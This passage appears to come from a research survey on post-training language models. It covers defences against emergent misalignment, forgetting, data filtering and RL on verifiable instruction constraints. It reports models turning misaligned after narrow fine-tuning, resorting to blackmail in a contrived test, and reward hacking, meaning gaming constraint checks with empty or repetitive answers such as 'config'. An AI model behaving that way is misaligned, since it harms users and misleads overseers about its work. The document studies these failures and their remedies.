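A simpler experiment showed the same limit more clearly. The researchers taught the Gemma model a rule that assigns colours to points depending on a trigger word, then reversed the rule for words expressing positive emotions. Accuracy on every other category of words fell to zero. Adding one word from another category to the data protected that word and little else, but adding five began to protect related words that weren't in the data.

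A commenter on the study asked why mixing in protective data and applying a KL penalty gave such different results. The commenter argued that if the protective answers came from the reference model, the penalty should act much like a larger share of protective data. The commenter also asked how well-behaved answers could make a model less aligned. One of the researchers replied that the answers had not come from the reference model. They were the preferred answers in preference pairs, and some were better than the rejected answer without being good. Mixing trained the model to imitate these answers, while the penalty kept it close to its original behaviour. The researcher agreed that the comparison should be repeated with the reference model's own answers.

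### Why another study favours mixing

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) ranked the methods differently in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on four sets of subtly harmful answers, about code, law, medicine and security, and tested it on general questions. Mixing in ordinary instruction data worked best overall, provided they chose the examples carefully.

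To choose them, the researchers took models that they had deliberately misaligned on the other three subjects. For each candidate answer, they compared the average loss per token under these models, $\bar{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{mis}}$, with the loss under the aligned model, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{al}}$:

$$s = \frac{\bar{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{mis}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{al}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{al}} + \varepsilon}.$$

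An answer with losses of 1.2 and 0.8 scores about 0.5. A high score means that misalignment makes the answer much less probable, so training on it should push against misalignment. The small constant $\varepsilon$ stops answers with a tiny loss from dominating. Many of the top answers were refusals, and training on them made the model incoherent on general questions, so the researchers removed them.

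The study also tested inoculation prompting, which trains the model with a system prompt describing it as an evil, malicious assistant, then removes the prompt at test time. The idea is that the prompt already makes harmful answers likely, so training needs to change the weights less. A related method, preventative steering, adds a vector for "evil" to the activations during training. LDIFS is a form of representation matching that compares every fifth layer. The table averages results over the four subjects, with one training run for each.

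| Qwen2.5 7B, % of answers | Misaligned, general questions | Incoherent, general questions | Misaligned, trained subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19.2 |
| LDIFS | 18.8 | 17.8 | 36.0 |
| Preventative steering | 0.8 | 4.1 | 22.8 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 14.0 | 34.6 |
| Random mixed-in data | 2.2 | 18.5 | 35.5 |
| Selected mixed-in data | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.3 |
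| Mixed-in prompts, model's own answers | 1.9 | 14.5 | 36.6 |

A high figure in the last column is good because it means the model learned what the data taught. Only selected data produced both a high figure there and a rate near 1% on general questions. Inoculation prompting was weak here, though it worked well on the 32-billion-parameter model.

The two studies' results differ mainly because they applied the KL penalty to different text. In the seven-method comparison, the penalty covered only the protective examples, so it did not restrict changes to the medical answers. Kaczér and colleagues applied it to the harmful training examples, where it opposes the change that training is supposed to make, which is why it nearly halved misalignment on the trained subjects. LDIFS, which also compared activations on the training examples, had almost no effect at the strength the researchers chose.

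The second study also mixed in better data. It used a similar amount, 270 examples (5% of 5,400), but the answers covered a wide range of ordinary requests. The two studies also counted misalignment differently. Kaczér and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if it scored below 30, so an answer that scored 60 would count as misaligned in the other study but not in theirs. Mixing may have left mild damage that their threshold missed.

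The last row of the table partly answers the commenter's question. Compared with random data, using the reference model's own answers made the trained model more coherent but reduced misalignment only slightly more. Neither study tried a KL penalty on the selected examples.

Kaczér and colleagues also measured whether each defence interfered with harmless learning. In one task, the symbols for arithmetic operations swapped meanings. Ordinary SFT reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three swapped versions, while the model with the KL penalty stayed at 0% or 1%. On questions in Faroese, a language the model had probably seen little of, accuracy was slightly higher with the penalty, at 44.6% against 41.6% without it. A KL penalty on the training data is therefore risky for a provider that doesn't know what its customers will teach the model.

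Preventative steering impeded learning in RL. Training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K raised accuracy from 66.3% to 90.7%, but with the "evil" vector applied at the strength used elsewhere in the study, accuracy dropped to 38.3%. In RL the model trains on its own output, so a vector that distorts its writing also degrades its training data. Inoculation prompting and mixed-in data did not impede learning.

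### Protecting several abilities by projection

The projection formula protects only the average loss on one set of examples. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, extended it to several abilities for use in safety training. Their method, OGPSA, computes one gradient for each ability and turns these into directions at right angles to one another, the columns of a matrix $U$. It then removes all of them from the safety gradient $g$:

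$$\tilde{g} = g - U U^{\top} g.$$

The projected update reduces the safety loss fastest among updates that leave every reference loss unchanged for a very small step. Projection also discards changes that would have improved the protected abilities, because it removes any movement that would change a reference loss, whether the loss would rise or fall.

Sun and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on 10,000 safety examples and used up to 200 examples each to protect helpfulness and truthfulness. The table shows results for Llama after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one without a separate reward model. StrongREJECT measures how well a model resists harmful requests.

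| Llama 3.1 8B | StrongREJECT | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.6 | 67.3 | 71.1 |
| DPO | 97.7 | 41.2 | 66.2 |
| DPO with 10,000 general examples | 57.3 | 64.5 | 71.4 |
| DPO with OGPSA | 85.9 | 63.8 | 71.6 |

OGPSA recovered most of the lost instruction following but lowered safety by about 12 points. Mixing in general data recovered slightly more but undid nearly all the effect of the safety training. In this comparison, OGPSA's projection clearly gave a better trade-off.

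The study's average gain is a poor measure of how much OGPSA helps. For SFT followed by DPO on Llama, OGPSA raised the average gain from 19.7% to 33.0%. This average is the mean relative change over ten benchmarks, so a small change in a very low score counts heavily. One of the ten is SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions on which the original model scored 1.90%. OGPSA raised the SimpleQA score after training from 0.28% to 3.28%, which adds 15.8 points to the average, more than the entire 13.3-point improvement. On the other nine benchmarks together, OGPSA did slightly worse than plain training by this measure, largely because its safety scores were somewhat lower.

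The choice of reference examples determines what projection protects. Qwen's SimpleQA score after DPO was 1.94% with only the helpfulness direction and 3.17% with only the truthfulness direction, compared with 3.33% for the original model. The directions also go out of date. When Sun and colleagues computed them only once, SimpleQA fell to 1.50%, no better than plain DPO. Springer and colleagues' theory predicts this failure. Refreshing the directions every five steps kept the score at 3.35%. The extra gradients lengthened an SFT run from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, while mixing in general data instead took 4 hours 5 minutes.

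### Replaying the model's own answers

Developers who fine-tune a model on one task after another often replay some examples from earlier tasks. In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) keep the old prompts but replace the stored answers with the model's own. After each task, they have the current model answer prompts from all earlier tasks, rank the answers with a scoring rule, and add the best ones to the next task's training data. The rest of training is ordinary SFT. Training on these answers acts, by the identity given above, roughly like a KL penalty towards the latest version of the model.

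One study trained Qwen2.5 7B on eight tasks in a row, including meeting summaries, code completion and science questions. Without replay, accuracy on earlier tasks had fallen by an average of 13.9 points by the end. Replaying stored answers equal to 1% of the new task's data reduced the fall to 4.3 points, and replaying the model's own best answers (on-policy replay) reduced it to 2.3. With self-distillation, which penalises divergence from a teacher copy of the model, accuracy fell by 1.0 point, but the model barely learned to summarise meetings, scoring 27.8 against 63.8 with on-policy replay.

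A variant of the method ranks the model's responses by the probability the model assigns them, so it doesn't need correct answers. It caused similarly little forgetting overall, but it did worse on one set of arithmetic problems, where the model assigned high probability to wrong answers.

Training on the model's own outputs wasn't enough by itself to limit forgetting. When the researchers replayed the lowest-scoring answers instead of the highest, at a 10% budget, forgetting rose from 0.65 to 3.47 points, compared with 1.37 points for stored answers. They explain this through a bound on KL divergence, but a simpler explanation is that low-scoring answers are mostly wrong, and a model trained on its mistakes will repeat them. A test with unfiltered answers would help distinguish between these explanations.

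Irregularities in the reported numbers weaken the case for the method. The scores listed for the eight tasks average 65.5% for ordinary replay and 66.1% for on-policy replay, but the paper gives overall accuracies of 62.6% and 65.5%. Using the listed scores shrinks the gain in accuracy from 2.9 points to 0.6. The paper also reports replicating the result on a second model, Qwen3 8B, but the scores for the variant that needs no correct answers can't count as independent confirmation. Each of the eight is exactly 2.58 points above the Qwen2.5 7B score on the same task, and separate training runs on different models would not differ by a constant.

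### Choosing which preferences to train on

Some training examples do more damage than others, and leaving them out costs nothing during training. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, looked for such examples in preference data. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the DPO loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right).$$

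BALIGN gives each pair of preferred and rejected answers a risk score with three parts. The first rises with the gap between the two answers' average log-probability per token under the original model. Training on the pair teaches the model little if the preferred answer is already much more likely, and must change the weights a lot if the rejected one is. The second rises with the difference in length, because longer answers contribute more tokens to the gradient whatever their quality. The third is vocabulary overlap with general benchmark data, on the theory that similar text leads to conflicting updates.

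To test each score separately, the researchers split a dataset into fifths by that score and trained Llama 3.1 8B on each fifth. Training on the fifth with the largest probability gaps lowered general benchmark results by 3.48 points, compared with 0.08 for the fifth with the smallest gaps. Differences in length also affected forgetting, though less regularly. Overlap in vocabulary did not predict forgetting, but the model learned less about the preferences from pairs with more overlap.

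BALIGN then trains on the 5% of pairs with the lowest total risk. In the test on harmlessness, Llama lost 5.42 points of general capability when trained on the full dataset, 0.93 when trained on BALIGN's selection, and 1.08 when trained on a random 5% of the data. Almost all the protection came from training on less data. Selecting pairs by risk mainly improved learning. The share of test pairs in which the model gave the preferred answer the higher probability rose by 10.82 points with BALIGN's selection, 7.00 with random pairs, and 8.67 with the full dataset. This measure doesn't show whether the model writes better answers. Selection takes little compute, at most one pass of the data through the original model.

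### Why deleting bad examples often fails

Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (June 2026) reported that filtering SFT data to remove examples of an unwanted behaviour works surprisingly poorly. The approach had looked promising for Gemini because the company's earlier *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* attributed most of the model's safety-relevant behaviour to pretraining and SFT rather than RL.

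The researchers trained the pre-SFT version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the data for Olmo 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, the trained model often doubted that the year was 2026 and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. These traits largely disappeared when the training instead used Olmo's original answers, which other models had written for the same prompts, so the main cause was the answers rather than the prompts. A third trait, expressing distress when a user repeatedly says an answer is wrong, depended little on which model wrote the training answers.

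The next experiment compared deleting examples with replacing them. In 734 of the 10,000 prompts, at least one of the two answers mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers with Olmo's on these prompts alone removed the confusion about dates, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. Likewise, replacing the answers to 540 prompts that led to role-play removed the blackmail, but deleting those prompts had almost no effect.

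Deletion removes bad examples without showing the model what to do instead. The remaining answers still come from Gemini, and the model generalises from them to questions about dates. Replacement adds examples that contradict the habit, much as adding the input $(1,0)$ with its old output corrected the two-weight model. Google DeepMind could not determine whether the habit survives deletion because the filter misses milder instances or because the model infers a whole persona from the rest of the data. The result is evidence against subliminal learning, in which a model passes on traits through unrelated data. That effect requires teacher and student to start from the same weights, and here they started from different ones.

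In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee found the same problem with a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. They scored 25,000 training examples for their influence on seven habits, using methods from an AI judge to gradient-based estimates, then deleted the highest-scoring 10% or 25% and retrained. For most habits, this worked no better than deleting examples at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet deleting the top 10% didn't make the model use such wording any less. Even removing all bold type from the training data didn't reduce the model's use of bold.

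The researchers suggest that the model had probably learned an assistant persona before SFT, and that almost any assistant data brings it out. Models trained only on coding problems also showed most of the habits. The exception was refusing harmful requests, which training on code did not produce and filtering did reduce. Filtering also worked when the researchers planted the cause themselves, by mixing 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless examples. The AI judge found 97% of the risky examples, and deleting the examples it selected cut misaligned answers from 18.7% to zero. So deletion can work when a distinct set of examples teaches a behaviour, but not when the data brings out behaviour the model had already learned.

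### Tracing behaviour to individual examples

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) describes how Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, tried to find harmful lessons in preference data before training. The method passes both answers in each pair through the model and uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into features that often match recognisable concepts. If a feature appears more often in preferred answers than in rejected ones, training will probably strengthen it.

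They tested this on Dolci, Ai2's public preference dataset of about 260,000 pairs. For features grouped across the whole dataset, the predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how Llama 3.1 8B changed after DPO. For behaviour tied to particular kinds of prompt, they accounted for 58%. The researchers measured these changes on prompts from Dolci, so the figures don't show how well the method predicts changes in answers to unrelated questions.

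DPO on Dolci improved general capability but made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. Ai2 (2026) reports that Goodfire traced part of this to individual pairs in which the preferred answer complied and the rejected one didn't. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* explains that many of these requests used a fictional setting as an excuse, such as a world without ethics in which a rogue AI looks for a drug dealer. Goodfire's analysis also found a cluster that few people would think to test for, made up of fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

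To remove an unwanted lesson, Bhalla and colleagues compared deleting data with several changes to training. One of these, reward shaping, subtracts a score $s$ for the unwanted concept from the reward:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y).$$

Reward shaping can also strengthen a concept if the sign is reversed. Used this way for refusals in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, it was the only method that fairly consistently made models refuse more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones, while keeping much of the gain in capability. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement on this problem. Unlike deletion, reward shaping can push a behaviour further than the data would.

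Other habits were harder to isolate. When the researchers tried to suppress one formatting habit, such as bold type, most methods also suppressed others, such as tables and emoji. Filters based on sparse autoencoder features were more selective but removed less of the target habit. Of four behaviours tied to particular prompts, including flattering users who had nonsensical physics theories, only inventing web links fell by a statistically significant amount, and it didn't fall all the way to its level before DPO. The tendency to write strange fan fiction persisted even after the researchers deleted the matching preference pairs. They then found a much larger cluster of such stories in the data from the earlier SFT stage.

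## Training models to satisfy checkable constraints

Developers can train a model to obey word limits or formatting rules using RL with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and the result determines the reward. This doesn't require example answers that follow the rules. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) presents a recipe for this training that several later studies build on. Software can also enforce some formats while the model writes, without any training.

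### From a request to a reward

The recipe starts with ordinary requests from Tülu 3's SFT data. A script appends up to six constraints to each request, such as a maximum number of sentences or a keyword that must appear three times. The constraints come from 54 templates, 25 from IFEval and 29 from a new set called IFTrain. The script fills in the numbers and keywords at random and uses a list of conflicts to avoid contradictory constraints. Most experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 of these prompts. Pyatkin and colleagues wrote the new templates and their checking programs by hand, but a large model can do much of this work. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), Qwen3-235B combined two to six constraints per request and wrote a Python checker for each.

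During training, the model answers each prompt several times, and the programs check every answer. For a prompt with $n$ constraints, the reward is

$$r = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\, m_i\, w_i,$$

where $v_i$ is the result of the $i$-th check, and the multiplier $m_i$ and weight $w_i$ allow some constraints to count more than others. If all constraints count equally and the maximum is 1, the reward is simply the fraction of constraints that the answer satisfies. Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026), in *MDP-GRPO*, use this version.

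GRPO turns these rewards into an advantage for each answer, which determines how strongly training makes it more or less likely:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a prompt has three constraints and four answers satisfy one, two, two and three of them. The advantages are about −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, so training moves the model towards the last answer and away from the first. If all four answers satisfy two constraints, every advantage is zero and the prompt teaches nothing. Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues report that such groups are common early in training. They made answers more varied by sampling them at different levels of randomness, and also changed how GRPO calculates the advantage. Together, their changes improved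 strict constraint satisfaction by up to 5.0% on Llama 3.2 3B.

### Testing constraints that the model hasn't practised

A model could score well on IFEval by mastering its 25 templates. Pyatkin and colleagues therefore built IFBench, whose 300 prompts combine 58 other templates with requests from real conversations. One constraint allows only words whose length is a prime number, and another requires two statements for every question. Strict scoring checks the answer as written, while loose scoring also checks it after removing certain formatting and the first or last line, so that an introductory remark doesn't cause a failure. In 2025, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench.

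The table shows how RL changed Tülu 3 8B after SFT and DPO. The last row shows RL with an added reward model, an attempted remedy discussed at the end of this section.

| Tülu 3 8B, % | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 | 68.7 |
| RL on constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 | 66.4 |
| RL on constraints with a reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 | – | – |

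The skill transferred to unfamiliar constraints, with the largest gain on IFBench's rules about individual words, where accuracy rose from 7.0% to 48.1%. Training on prompts with five or six constraints worked better than training on prompts with up to three, although no test prompt has more than three. Training on a wider range of numbers than the test uses was at least as good as training on the same range, but training only on numbers outside the test range was worse.

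RL's advantage over other training methods is less certain on unfamiliar constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues also used the checking programs to build preference pairs and ran DPO on the same prompts. From the same starting model, GRPO scored 89.7% on IFEval and DPO scored 79.7%, but on IFBench they scored 30.6% and 29.3%.

Scores on mathematics and general knowledge fell only slightly, as expected from the earlier comparisons of RL with SFT. But the AlpacaEval score for ordinary chat answers fell by more than a third. This drop would not have shown up on either constraint benchmark.

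### Adding a judge for soft constraints

Many requests include soft constraints, such as an encouraging tone, that a simple program can't check. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses a program to check the hard constraints and a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, to check the soft ones. Each gives a score of 1 if the answer meets all the constraints it checks and 0 otherwise. The reward is the average of the two scores, so an answer that meets every length and keyword rule but has the wrong tone earns 0.5.

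They trained the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B on about 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints. Its IFEval score rose from 68.4% to 84.5% and its AlpacaEval score from 7.9% to 22.0%. This looks better than Pyatkin and colleagues' result, but the starting model had not been through preference training and had more to gain. Comparisons between rewards are more informative. On CFBench, which covers both kinds of constraint, the model scored 63% before training, 72% after training with both the programs and the judge, and 59% after training with the programs alone. About 78% of the constraints in the training data were soft, so the programs left most of each request unchecked. Training with the judge alone gave 81.7% on IFEval, a little worse than the combination.

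The judge, QwQ-32B, used eight GPUs and accounted for about 80% of the time per training step. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on QwQ-32B's judgments needed only one GPU, but the model trained with it scored 80.0% on IFEval.

VerIF's gains also didn't extend to unusual hard constraints. *STAIF* (Hong, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested the VerIF model on IFBench, where it scored 23.5%, compared with 22.1% for its starting model. This may be because VerIF's programs check only length, format and keywords. *STAIF* trained the same starting model first on soft constraints, using preference data, and then on hard ones, using RL. The resulting model scored 90.4% on IFEval and 50.3% on IFBench, and its score on MT-Bench, which tests conversation, rose from 6.3 to 7.1 out of 10. But MT-Bench's questions don't include these constraints, so the test doesn't measure whether the model still answers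 constrained requests well.

### Obedient answers with little in them

In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) measured the quality of those answers. They gave models the IFBench prompts and recorded constraint satisfaction as usual. They then had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rate from 1 to 10 how well each answer handled the request apart from the constraint.

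In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro answered a question with a substantial explanation, which the judges scored 9.33 on average. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which averaged 2.00 with the judges but gets full marks on IFBench. The model could have met the constraint by writing an explanation that contained five numbers.

Frontier models showed a similar pattern. All of them answered the requests well without constraints, but adding a constraint lowered quality, and the largest drops were among the models that satisfied constraints most often. A model can therefore score high on IFBench while answering poorly. Yet Artificial Analysis, which publishes widely used model rankings, assesses instruction following only by IFBench's constraint satisfaction.

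Some loss of quality is unavoidable. For example, a model that follows the IFBench constraint "Only output this sentence here, ignore all other requests" must leave the user's request unanswered. But only a few of the benchmark's 58 templates rule out an answer in this way.

Yoon and colleagues found evidence that training contributes to the problem by comparing three pairs of public Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after RL with verifiable rewards. In each pair, the later model satisfied more constraints but gave worse answers. Olmo 3's RL stage also covered other tasks, so the constraint reward may not have been the only cause.

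The researchers therefore ran their own training on Pyatkin and colleagues' data. They used Tülu 3 8B and two sizes of Qwen3, 1.7B and 4B. They trained each Qwen3 model with and without written reasoning, which can itself affect how well a model follows instructions. Averaged over these five configurations, RL on constraints raised satisfaction from 26.98% to 44.93% and lowered quality from 4.51 to 2.96. Quality fell by an average of 1.26 points even on prompts where the model had already satisfied the constraint before training. A conflict between constraint and request can't explain this drop, because the original model had already given better answers that passed. One prompt asked for an explanation of a Python function in which no word appears more than five times. The original model wrote a short, correct explanation that passed the check, but after RL the model's whole answer was "config".

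*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) independently found the same failure when training Qwen2.5 7B on IFTrain. The model's IFBench score rose from 27.0% to 43.0%, but over the same 180 training steps the median length of its answers fell from 114 words to 28.5, and by step 390 it was 18. Its score on AdvancedIF, which checks answers against criteria written by experts, fell from 39.2% to 37.4%.

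A model can easily satisfy many constraints by answering briefly, because a short answer has few chances to break a rule. When a constraint requires a long answer, the model can repeat itself instead. In an example from Pyatkin and colleagues, a prompt asked for the best price for a shop's flowers, in at least 972 words and with certain keywords. Their over-trained model kept repeating the keywords and never mentioned a price.

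### What the reward leaves out

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to identify what is missing. Let $x$ be the request, $c$ the constraints and $y$ an answer. The probability of the answer given both is

$$p(y \mid x, c) = \frac{p(c \mid x, y)\; p(y \mid x)}{p(c \mid x)}.$$

The denominator is the same for every answer, so the best answer is the one that maximises

$$\log p(c \mid x, y) + \log p(y \mid x).$$

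The checking program measures the first term, whether the answer meets the constraints. The reward does not include the second term, the probability of the answer given the request alone. The full explanation of the Python function and the word "config" both pass the check, so they earn the same reward, although only the explanation is a plausible reply to the request.

The obvious remedy is to reward the second term as well. The probability of a whole answer shrinks with every token, however, which would again favour very short answers. Yoon and colleagues therefore use the average per token under the reference model $\pi_0$:

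$$\ell(y; x) = \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

When they added a bonus to the reward that grew with this average, Qwen3 1.7B learned to repeat itself. After a phrase has appeared a few times, a language model assigns a high probability to another repetition, so each one raises the average. The mean value of $\ell$ rose from −1.50 to −0.68, and the average answer grew from 485 tokens to 1,677. Quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91, lower than after training without the bonus.

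### Rewarding a range of likelihoods

The researchers' method, CALIF, rewards a moderate likelihood instead of the highest possible one. Before training, the reference model answers each prompt twice, once with the constraints and once without. Both answers get a likelihood given the request alone, $\ell_0$ for the constrained answer and $\ell_1$ for the unconstrained one. Normally $\ell_0$ is the lower of the two, and the reward for a new answer with likelihood $\ell$ is

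$$r_{\text{CALIF}} = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ r + \alpha & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } r > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $r$ is the fraction of constraints satisfied and $\alpha$ is 0.1. (If $\ell_0$ is the higher one, there is no bonus, and answers above $\ell_1$ still get zero.)

Suppose $\ell_0$ is −1.5 and $\ell_1$ is −0.8, and three answers satisfy every constraint. An answer at −5 is less natural than the model's reply before training, so it earns 1 and no bonus. An answer at −1.2 earns 1.1. An answer at −0.5 earns nothing because it is more predictable than the model's own unconstrained answer, and such high predictability often indicates repetition.

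Even a bonus of 0.1 can matter because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within each group. If eight answers all pass the check and four also get the bonus, those four have advantages of about 1 and the others about −1, almost regardless of the bonus's size. This probably explains why even a bonus of 0.001 preserved quality in the researchers' tests.

The next table gives the results for Qwen3 1.7B without reasoning, including versions of CALIF with one of the two limits removed.

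| Qwen3 1.7B | Constraint satisfaction (%) | Quality (1–10) | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 22.2 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Constraint reward only | 41.4 | 2.16 | 152 |
| With direct likelihood bonus | 36.8 | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF | 28.8 | 4.01 | 550 |
| CALIF without lower limit | 43.0 | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without upper limit | 30.7 | 3.51 | 780 |

Without the lower limit, the model gave very short answers, as it did with the constraint reward alone. Without the upper limit, its answers grew longer and worse.

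Averaged over the five configurations, CALIF reached 34.64% constraint satisfaction and a quality score of 4.59. It kept quality at its original level but raised satisfaction by only 7.66 points, less than half the 17.95-point gain from ordinary training. Some of this shortfall may arise because CALIF judges a reply's quality by its probability given the request alone. A constraint such as putting every word on a new line makes even an excellent reply improbable by this measure, so the reply can fall below the lower limit and miss the bonus.

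CALIF still gives a better trade-off than strengthening the KL penalty. With a penalty strong enough to restore Qwen3 1.7B's original quality, ordinary training raised constraint satisfaction only to 23.0%, while CALIF raised it to 28.8%. CALIF also did better on three benchmarks whose criteria include content as well as format, beating the starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while ordinary training did so in 14.

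GPT-5.6 Sol rated quality in these training experiments, and model judges can be lenient. Goldstein and colleagues compared Gemma 4 31B's verdicts on single requirements with human labels and found that it accepted 45 of the 78 answers people had marked as failures. GPT-5.6 Sol may do better at rating quality, and leniency is unlikely to explain a fall from 4.51 to 2.96. But CALIF's average advantage of 0.08 over the original models is too small to count as an improvement in quality.

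### Putting quality into the reward

Pyatkin and colleagues also tried rewarding quality explicitly, by adding a reward model trained on human preferences. An answer that passes at least one check gains 1 point if the reward model's score is above 7 and loses 0.5 otherwise. For Tülu 3 8B, this restored most of the lost AlpacaEval score but kept only 4.5 of the 19.1 points that training had gained on IFBench.

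In *IFDECORATOR*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025) rewarded an answer only if it passed every check and a judge model found that it fulfilled the request's intent. They measured cheating with trap prompts that were not used in training. One asks for a blog title inside double angle brackets, and a model cheats by returning the word "title" in brackets. When they trained Qwen2.5 7B with only the programmatic checks, it cheated on up to 65.7% of the traps, and a KL penalty did not solve this. With the intent check, the rate was 7.6%, and the IFEval score still rose from 72.6% to 83.7%. The traps detect only four known kinds of cheating, so other kinds could go unnoticed.

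Yoon and colleagues compared CALIF with a bonus from a judge, Qwen3-30B. For Tülu 3 8B, the judge's bonus led to higher quality (5.43 against 5.23) but lower constraint satisfaction (26.9% against 29.8%). The judge was given the same instructions that the researchers used to measure quality, which probably helped its quality score. CALIF also needs less computation, because it reuses a reference model that training normally keeps in memory.

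Another option is to make the content itself a constraint. In Goldstein and colleagues' training set, each section of a requested document must cover stated points, and a judge checks each point against that section alone. Qwen2.5 7B kept writing full answers throughout this training, with median lengths of at least 389 words. But its IFBench score rose by only 0.8 points, compared with 16.0 after training on IFTrain. The method avoided empty answers but taught the model little about following unfamiliar hard constraints.

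Training on criteria written by experts has shown some transfer. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), RL on about 900 tasks with such criteria raised the share of criteria that Qwen3 4B satisfied on new tasks from 57.9% to 73.4%. The model's score on AdvancedIF's single-turn requests rose from 34.1% to 40.1%.

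## How long reasoning and patterns in the context weaken instructions

A model can understand an instruction and still not follow it. Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, told Hermes-4 70B, an open-weight model, to answer every question with "USA". They then inserted eight turns in which the assistant had answered "EU". In its written reasoning, the model restated the instruction, called the earlier answers a mistake and said it would answer "USA", but it then answered "EU".

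An instruction in a prompt influences the answer through the model's attention heads. At every token of the answer, each head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens it can see, so weight on the rest of the context leaves less for the instruction. Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, found that instructions act mainly while a model produces text. On five yes-or-no judgement tasks, the task information they could detect at the input tokens stayed largely the same whatever the prompt, and it correlated only weakly with the model's behaviour. A model can therefore hold the relevant information without acting on it.

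### Constraints on mathematical answers

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MathIF, a benchmark that tests whether these models still obey simple constraints after that reasoning. Each of its 420 prompts combines a mathematics problem with one to three verifiable constraints, such as answering in Chinese, using no commas or ending with a given phrase. The problems range from GSM8K to AIME, a difficult competition for US school students. A model passes a prompt if its answer meets every constraint, even if the mathematics is wrong.

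In May 2025, the best of 23 reasoning models, Qwen3 14B, passed 50.7% of the prompts. Size did not reliably predict how well a model followed instructions. Qwen3 4B passed 44.1%, while a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning passed 41.4%. Most models also solved fewer math problems when the prompts included constraints. Qwen3 32B fell from 72.6% to 70.0%, and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning fell from 52.9% to 31.7%.

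Fu and colleagues then trained models themselves to see how reasoning-focused training affects how well models follow instructions. For SFT they used 18,000 correct solutions written by the reasoning model QwQ-32B, and for RL they rewarded correct answers. Neither kind of training involved constraints. The mathematics column averages several benchmarks.

| | Qwen2.5 7B, prompts passed | Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math 7B, prompts passed | Qwen2.5-Math 7B, mathematics |
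|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.0% | 13.6% | 9.8% | 20.7% |
| SFT | 7.9% | 23.1% | 8.1% | 29.1% |
| SFT, then RL | 7.6% | 32.8% | 8.6% | 40.7% |
| RL only | 10.5% | 28.4% | 7.9% | 32.6% |

SFT halved the number of prompts that the general model passed, from 67 to 33. RL alone did less damage, which is consistent with the earlier comparisons of forgetting. The evidence from the mathematics model is much weaker because it failed more than 90% of the prompts before training, and its largest decline was eight prompts.

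When RL included a small extra reward for marking the reasoning as separate from the answer, the general model returned to 14.5%, but its mathematics score was 24.8% instead of 28.4%. The reward made little difference to the mathematics model.

### Whether the length of the reasoning is to blame

In three models that Fu and colleagues examined closely, answers that followed longer reasoning met fewer constraints. The length may not be the cause, because models tend to reason longer on harder problems, and they also met fewer constraints on those. Experiments that change the length directly are better evidence of its effect.

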